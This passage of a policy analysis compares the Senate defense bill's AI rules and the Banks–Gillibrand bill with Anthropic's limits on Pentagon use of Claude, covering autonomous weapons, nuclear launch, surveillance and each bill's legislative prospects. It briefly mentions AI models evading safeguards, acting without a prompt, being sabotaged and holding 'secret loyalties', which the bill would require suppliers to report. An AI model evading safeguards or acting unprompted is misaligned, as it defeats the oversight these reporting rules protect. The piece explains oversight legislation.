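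The committee would write into law the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which until now has come from a Pentagon directive that does not clearly define it. The draft partly defines the phrase. An autonomous weapon would have to let operators supervise it, intervene and shut it off. It would also have to include a fail-safe for returning to manual control and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon could no longer drop these rules by rewriting its own directive. Critics had faulted OpenAI's contract for leaving that possibility open.

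The draft also bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and sets up a central record of failures and near misses. It does not include a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in her own bill. The committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The other notable proposal came in October from Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Their bill, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and report any unauthorized access or sabotage. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model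 evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights and seven days to report a serious flaw. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

The table compares both bills with the restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep.

| | Anthropic's restrictions | Senate committee's defense bill | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
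|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Protections less specific than in other Democratic senators' bills | Reporting duties, not limits on use |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until they are reliable and have proper oversight | Allowed, with human judgment, testing and a way to stop them | Reporting duties, not limits on use |
| Nuclear launch | Not one of the two restrictions | AI may not make the decision | Reporting duties, not limits on use |
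| Who has to comply | The Pentagon, when it uses Claude | The Pentagon, whichever model it uses | Large AI suppliers |
| Who could change it | Anthropic and the Pentagon together | Congress | Congress |

The committee and Anthropic disagree less about weapons than they appear to. Amodei defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that takes humans "out of the loop entirely". One of the related bills before the U.S. Congress uses a broader definition, which would cover a drone that picks out tanks by itself even if an operator watches a screen and can call it off. The committee would allow such a drone once tests had settled whether it was reliable. Anthropic's restriction might allow it too, since a human is still in the loop, but the company could have objected that current models are too unreliable for the job. It wanted to withhold its model until it was itself satisfied with the model's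 reliability.

The committee's text leaves a much larger gap on surveillance, although that limit had the stronger legal case because it addressed something current law seems to allow. Even if the bill passes unchanged, an agency could probably still buy Americans' location records and use a model to build profiles from them.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill deals mainly with the danger from companies. The Pentagon would receive reports on who could alter a model and how the model had misbehaved, which would make it easier to audit for secret loyalties. But the public and Congress would learn little more about the executive.

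The defense bill would also be hard to enforce. Most military uses of AI are secret, and someone an agency has profiled may never find out and so could not sue. The committee assigns the checking of autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds. Neither the committee's summary nor the Arms Control Association's account mentions any right for suppliers to refuse uses they think are illegal.

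### Where the two bills stand

The defense bill has moved slowly. On 14 July, a Senate motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Cooper and Burke still had to use the Senate committee's draft when they compared the two versions in mid-October (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, still called for strong limits in the final act.

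A defense bill that stalls in the Senate can still become law. In several recent years, leaders of the two armed services committees have negotiated a final text even though the Senate never passed its own version. The AI rules could survive that process, or the negotiators could weaken or drop them in private. The Banks–Gillibrand bill was still only a proposal in October, and its best chance of passing this year may be as part of the defense bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

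### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about four matters of fact.

The claim about existing law is the easiest to check, and the evidence mostly supports Amodei, because agencies already buy Americans' location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court may eventually forbid this but has not yet. Thompson, who wants Anthropic to give way, accepts that many of the old safeguards came from the effort surveillance required rather than from law. People who agree that the law leaves this gap can still disagree about who should close it.

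The Pentagon has shown that it can change suppliers, though slowly, and it should be able to do so faster now that several companies have models on its classified networks. This weakens both the claim that one company's terms amount to a veto and any hope that one company's refusal will protect the public. But the evidence comes from a year when several companies had models of similar quality. If one company pulled far ahead, or if the military tuned its systems closely to one model, switching would become much harder and Thompson's argument would be more persuasive.

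Motives are hard to judge. Anthropic kept supplying Claude during a war while the government was trying to blacklist it, and it risked a great deal of money to keep its limits on Claude's use. This is fairly good evidence that the company did not want to sabotage the military, but weaker evidence of how it would behave with far more powerful models or different leaders. OpenAI and Google both dropped public limits on military work when they wanted the business, so a principle announced by one management may not last under the next. Officials' motives call for the same caution. The public should not have to rely on the character of Amodei or Hegseth, which is the best reason to prefer audits, published rules and several suppliers.

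Whether Congress will act matters most to those who want neither the companies nor the executive to decide. Congress has a mixed record. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the bill went no further. Congress does pass a defense act every year, which the Institute for Law & AI calls one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. The act for fiscal 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI and required a standard way to assess the models the department uses, but it let the Pentagon decide what the policy and the assessments would contain.

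Lawmakers have lately been more willing to confront the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check its power over policy after disputes about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. Two sections of *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) restrict travel money for the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic, though the section titles don't mention that dispute. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes stricter rules on surveillance more likely to reach a vote, but Trump could veto them, and few bills get the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Until a law passes, the executive sets the limits by default, because the Pentagon's own memorandum governs its contracts.
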